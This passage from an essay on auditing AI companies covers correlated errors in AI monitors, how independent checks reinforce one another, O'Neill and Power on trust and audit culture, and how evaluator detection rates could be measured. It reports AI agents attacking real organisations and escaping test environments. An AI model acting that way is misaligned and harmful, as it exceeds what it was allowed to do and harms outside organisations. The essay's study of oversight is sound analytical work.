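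Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and warned that people may rely more on AI oversight just as this happens. Both studies compared answers to test questions, which is a different task from searching a company's records. But they give evaluators a good reason to use models from other developers as well when investigating a company, and to have people read a random sample of what the tools dismissed.

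### How one check feeds another

The 66% figure assumes that the checks are independent. In practice, the findings of one check can help another. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). It found six runs, in three separate incidents, in which Claude had attacked real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, so someone sampling a few hundred would almost certainly have found nothing. Anthropic had little reason to search them all until another company's failure suggested what to look for.

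The same could happen with Halden, the invented company whose chatbot gives dangerous help in long conversations. If a newspaper printed the internal memo, every evaluator would know to test long conversations, and a regulator would know which document to demand. A finding that seems to achieve little by itself can therefore help other checks detect more.

Tips also lead people to investigate the same problems. If every evaluator is looking for agents that escape their test environments, there may be nobody checking how well the company guards its models against theft.

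### Who checks the checkers?

An old objection says that adding checks can never produce good grounds for trust. Applied to AI companies, it goes like this:

1. Outsiders should believe a company's safety claims only if an independent auditor has confirmed them.
2. They should believe the auditor only if somebody independent has checked the auditor.
3. The same applies to whoever checked the auditor, and so on without end.
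4. Nobody can complete an endless series of checks.
5. Outsiders therefore never have good reason to believe the company.

If every inspector needs another inspector, the result is what *A Question of Trust*, a Metapsychology review of a book by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, calls an "infinite regress of inspectors". In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) accepts that the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer. Auditors, examiners and police officers can all let people down. She concludes that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete, and that they should place it with care.

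The argument goes wrong at its second step, which treats an unchecked auditor as worthless. Doubt about an auditor makes its report less valuable, but not useless. If there is a 50% chance that the evaluator with the 60% detection rate is a fraud that gives everyone a clean report, a clean report still lowers the chance of a serious problem from 20% to about 16%, compared with 10% if the evaluator is known to be honest. Readers still need some reason to think that the auditor is honest, and they might find one in several places.

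Organizations can check each other without one overseeing all the rest. Irregular was testing Anthropic's models, and Anthropic discovered a failure in Irregular's tests by searching the records. But two parties who check each other may both prefer to keep quiet. Google and Irregular both knew about the Gemini break-ins from late July to mid-September, but the public learned of them only from press reports.

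When an evaluator publishes its methods, other experts can look for mistakes without trusting the evaluator. However, a developer can train its models to pass a published test, and even if the method is good, readers can't tell from it whether the evaluator saw all the relevant data.

One check is replication, in which a second team repeats the work. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. For a thorough inquiry, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Such tests would provide excellent evidence, but they depend on the company under investigation because only the developer can provide the models and data.

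An auditor with a good reputation has something to lose by lying. Arthur Andersen had one of the best reputations in accounting, but Koivula and Tlaie recall that it overlooked signs of fraud at Enron, an energy company that was paying it millions in consulting fees. Reputation works best when mistakes come to light quickly, and an evaluator who wrongly says that the risk of a catastrophe is low may look right for years.

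None of these replies identifies a checker that needs no checking. But a fraudulent evaluator would find it harder to satisfy several checks at once, especially if the people applying them had different interests. Agreement between checks is not enough to justify trust. O'Neill observes that reading more newspapers doesn't make a story more credible, because so many sources borrow from each other. She wants people to be able to trace a claim to its source and ask questions.

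### Trust and trustworthiness

*What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture by O'Neill, argues that it is a mistake to treat public trust as the goal, as discussions of AI audits often do. Trust is an attitude that people have towards an institution, while trustworthiness depends on what the institution is like. She cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. A patient can't tell from those figures whether to believe a particular doctor. Trustworthiness is harder to measure, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are doing.

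On this view, audits are worth having only if they help people tell the trustworthy from the untrustworthy. If OpenAI's embedded evaluators made the public more confident in the company while missing serious problems, they would have done harm. An audit would have succeeded even if it reduced public trust by revealing a real danger.

O'Neill also recommends judging particular claims instead of whole institutions, using evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. METR, for example, may deserve more trust on software agents, which it has tested for years, than on biological weapons. Its criticism of a developer may also be more believable than its praise, since it needs developers to keep giving it access.

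O'Neill wants accountability to make institutions behave better and to give people who aren't experts evidence they can use. An audit can do one without the other. The reports that California's AB 1405 requires might improve a company's conduct, but they won't help the public if the company keeps them private. Simple ratings have the opposite fault. Her example is the league table of schools that counts good exam marks as if every subject were equally hard. The letter grades that campaigners give AI companies are easy to read for much the same reason, since somebody has already decided how to weigh very different things.

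O'Neill goes further and suggests that elaborate accountability has damaged trust, since polls showed trust falling in the same decades that British institutions faced more audits and targets. This is weak evidence, because many other things changed in those years and she herself argues that what people tell pollsters is a poor guide to whom they rely on.

### The "audit society"

A more serious objection to audits is that they can produce paperwork and a feeling of safety in place of control. In *The Audit Society* (1999), Michael Power, who teaches accounting at the London School of Economics, argues that governments and the public expect more of audits than auditors can deliver. He also argues that audits change the organisations they examine, often for the worse, because people start to organise their work so that it can be audited. O'Neill describes British police who prepared such detailed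 files that they could bring fewer cases to court, and schools that had a reason to choose easier exams.

At Halden, an auditor might ask for proof that a named manager had approved every safety test. Staff would spend time collecting signatures, and the auditor would find the file complete. But the tests might still all be standalone questions, and the chatbot would keep failing in long conversations. Managers who had passed the audit might also be less willing to listen to the tester who wrote the memo.

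Defenders of auditing reply that this depends on the audit's design. The Gujarat experiment supports them, since new rules led auditors doing the same kind of yearly audit to report far more honestly. O'Neill's remedy is what she calls intelligent accountability, in which independent people with enough time and experience judge the work itself rather than rely on standard indicators. For an AI audit, this would mean letting the auditor change the tests when the signed forms look too neat.

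The reply shows that good audits are possible, but not that companies or governments will choose them. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power observes that auditing keeps expanding despite widespread criticism, and that organisations may adopt practices of doubtful value because doing so makes them look legitimate. A superficial audit may satisfy a developer that wants to reassure customers before a share sale, or a government that wants to announce that it has dealt with AI risk.

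### Evidence that a monitor deserves trust

Monitors can offer evidence about themselves, and some kinds are much better than others. The easiest kind to offer is disclosure of redactions and other limits. METR begins its report on the Hugging Face attack by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. It adds that OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had over 100. METR also admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

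Such statements let readers allow for the pressure on METR, but they must still trust METR's judgment of how much the missing material matters. Stating limits can also improve the evidence. After METR noted gaps in the data, OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts and invited the team back, so a planned two-day visit grew into three visits.

Published disagreement, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey, is stronger evidence, because the evaluator has something to lose by publishing it. But an evaluator could publish its small disagreements and keep quiet about a large one. Disagreements between evaluators would also be useful, because two groups that study the same developer for years and never differ may share a blind spot.

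A re-audit tests the first auditor's work directly, as the unannounced re-checks in Gujarat did. It is most informative when the second auditor has different staff, uses different methods and can ask for records the first never saw, because otherwise it may repeat the original mistake.

The best evidence would be a known error rate, which researchers have measured for journal reviewers by planting mistakes in papers. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate AI judges are and which errors they share. A developer could assess evaluators by hiding known faults in a test model or a set of records and asking several organisations to look for them. If they all missed the same faults, that would also be evidence that their failures are correlated.

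Even a small trial with planted faults would help readers judge a clean report, which they can currently only guess at. If an evaluator found 12 of 20 planted faults, its detection rate would probably be between about 36% and 81%. With a 20% prior chance of a serious problem and a 10% false alarm rate, a clean report from that evaluator would lower the chance to between 5% and 15%, which is still a wide range. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the trial could overstate the evaluator's detection rate. Readers would also have to trust whoever plants the faults, but that person could deposit a sealed list beforehand and publish it afterwards so that anyone could check the score.
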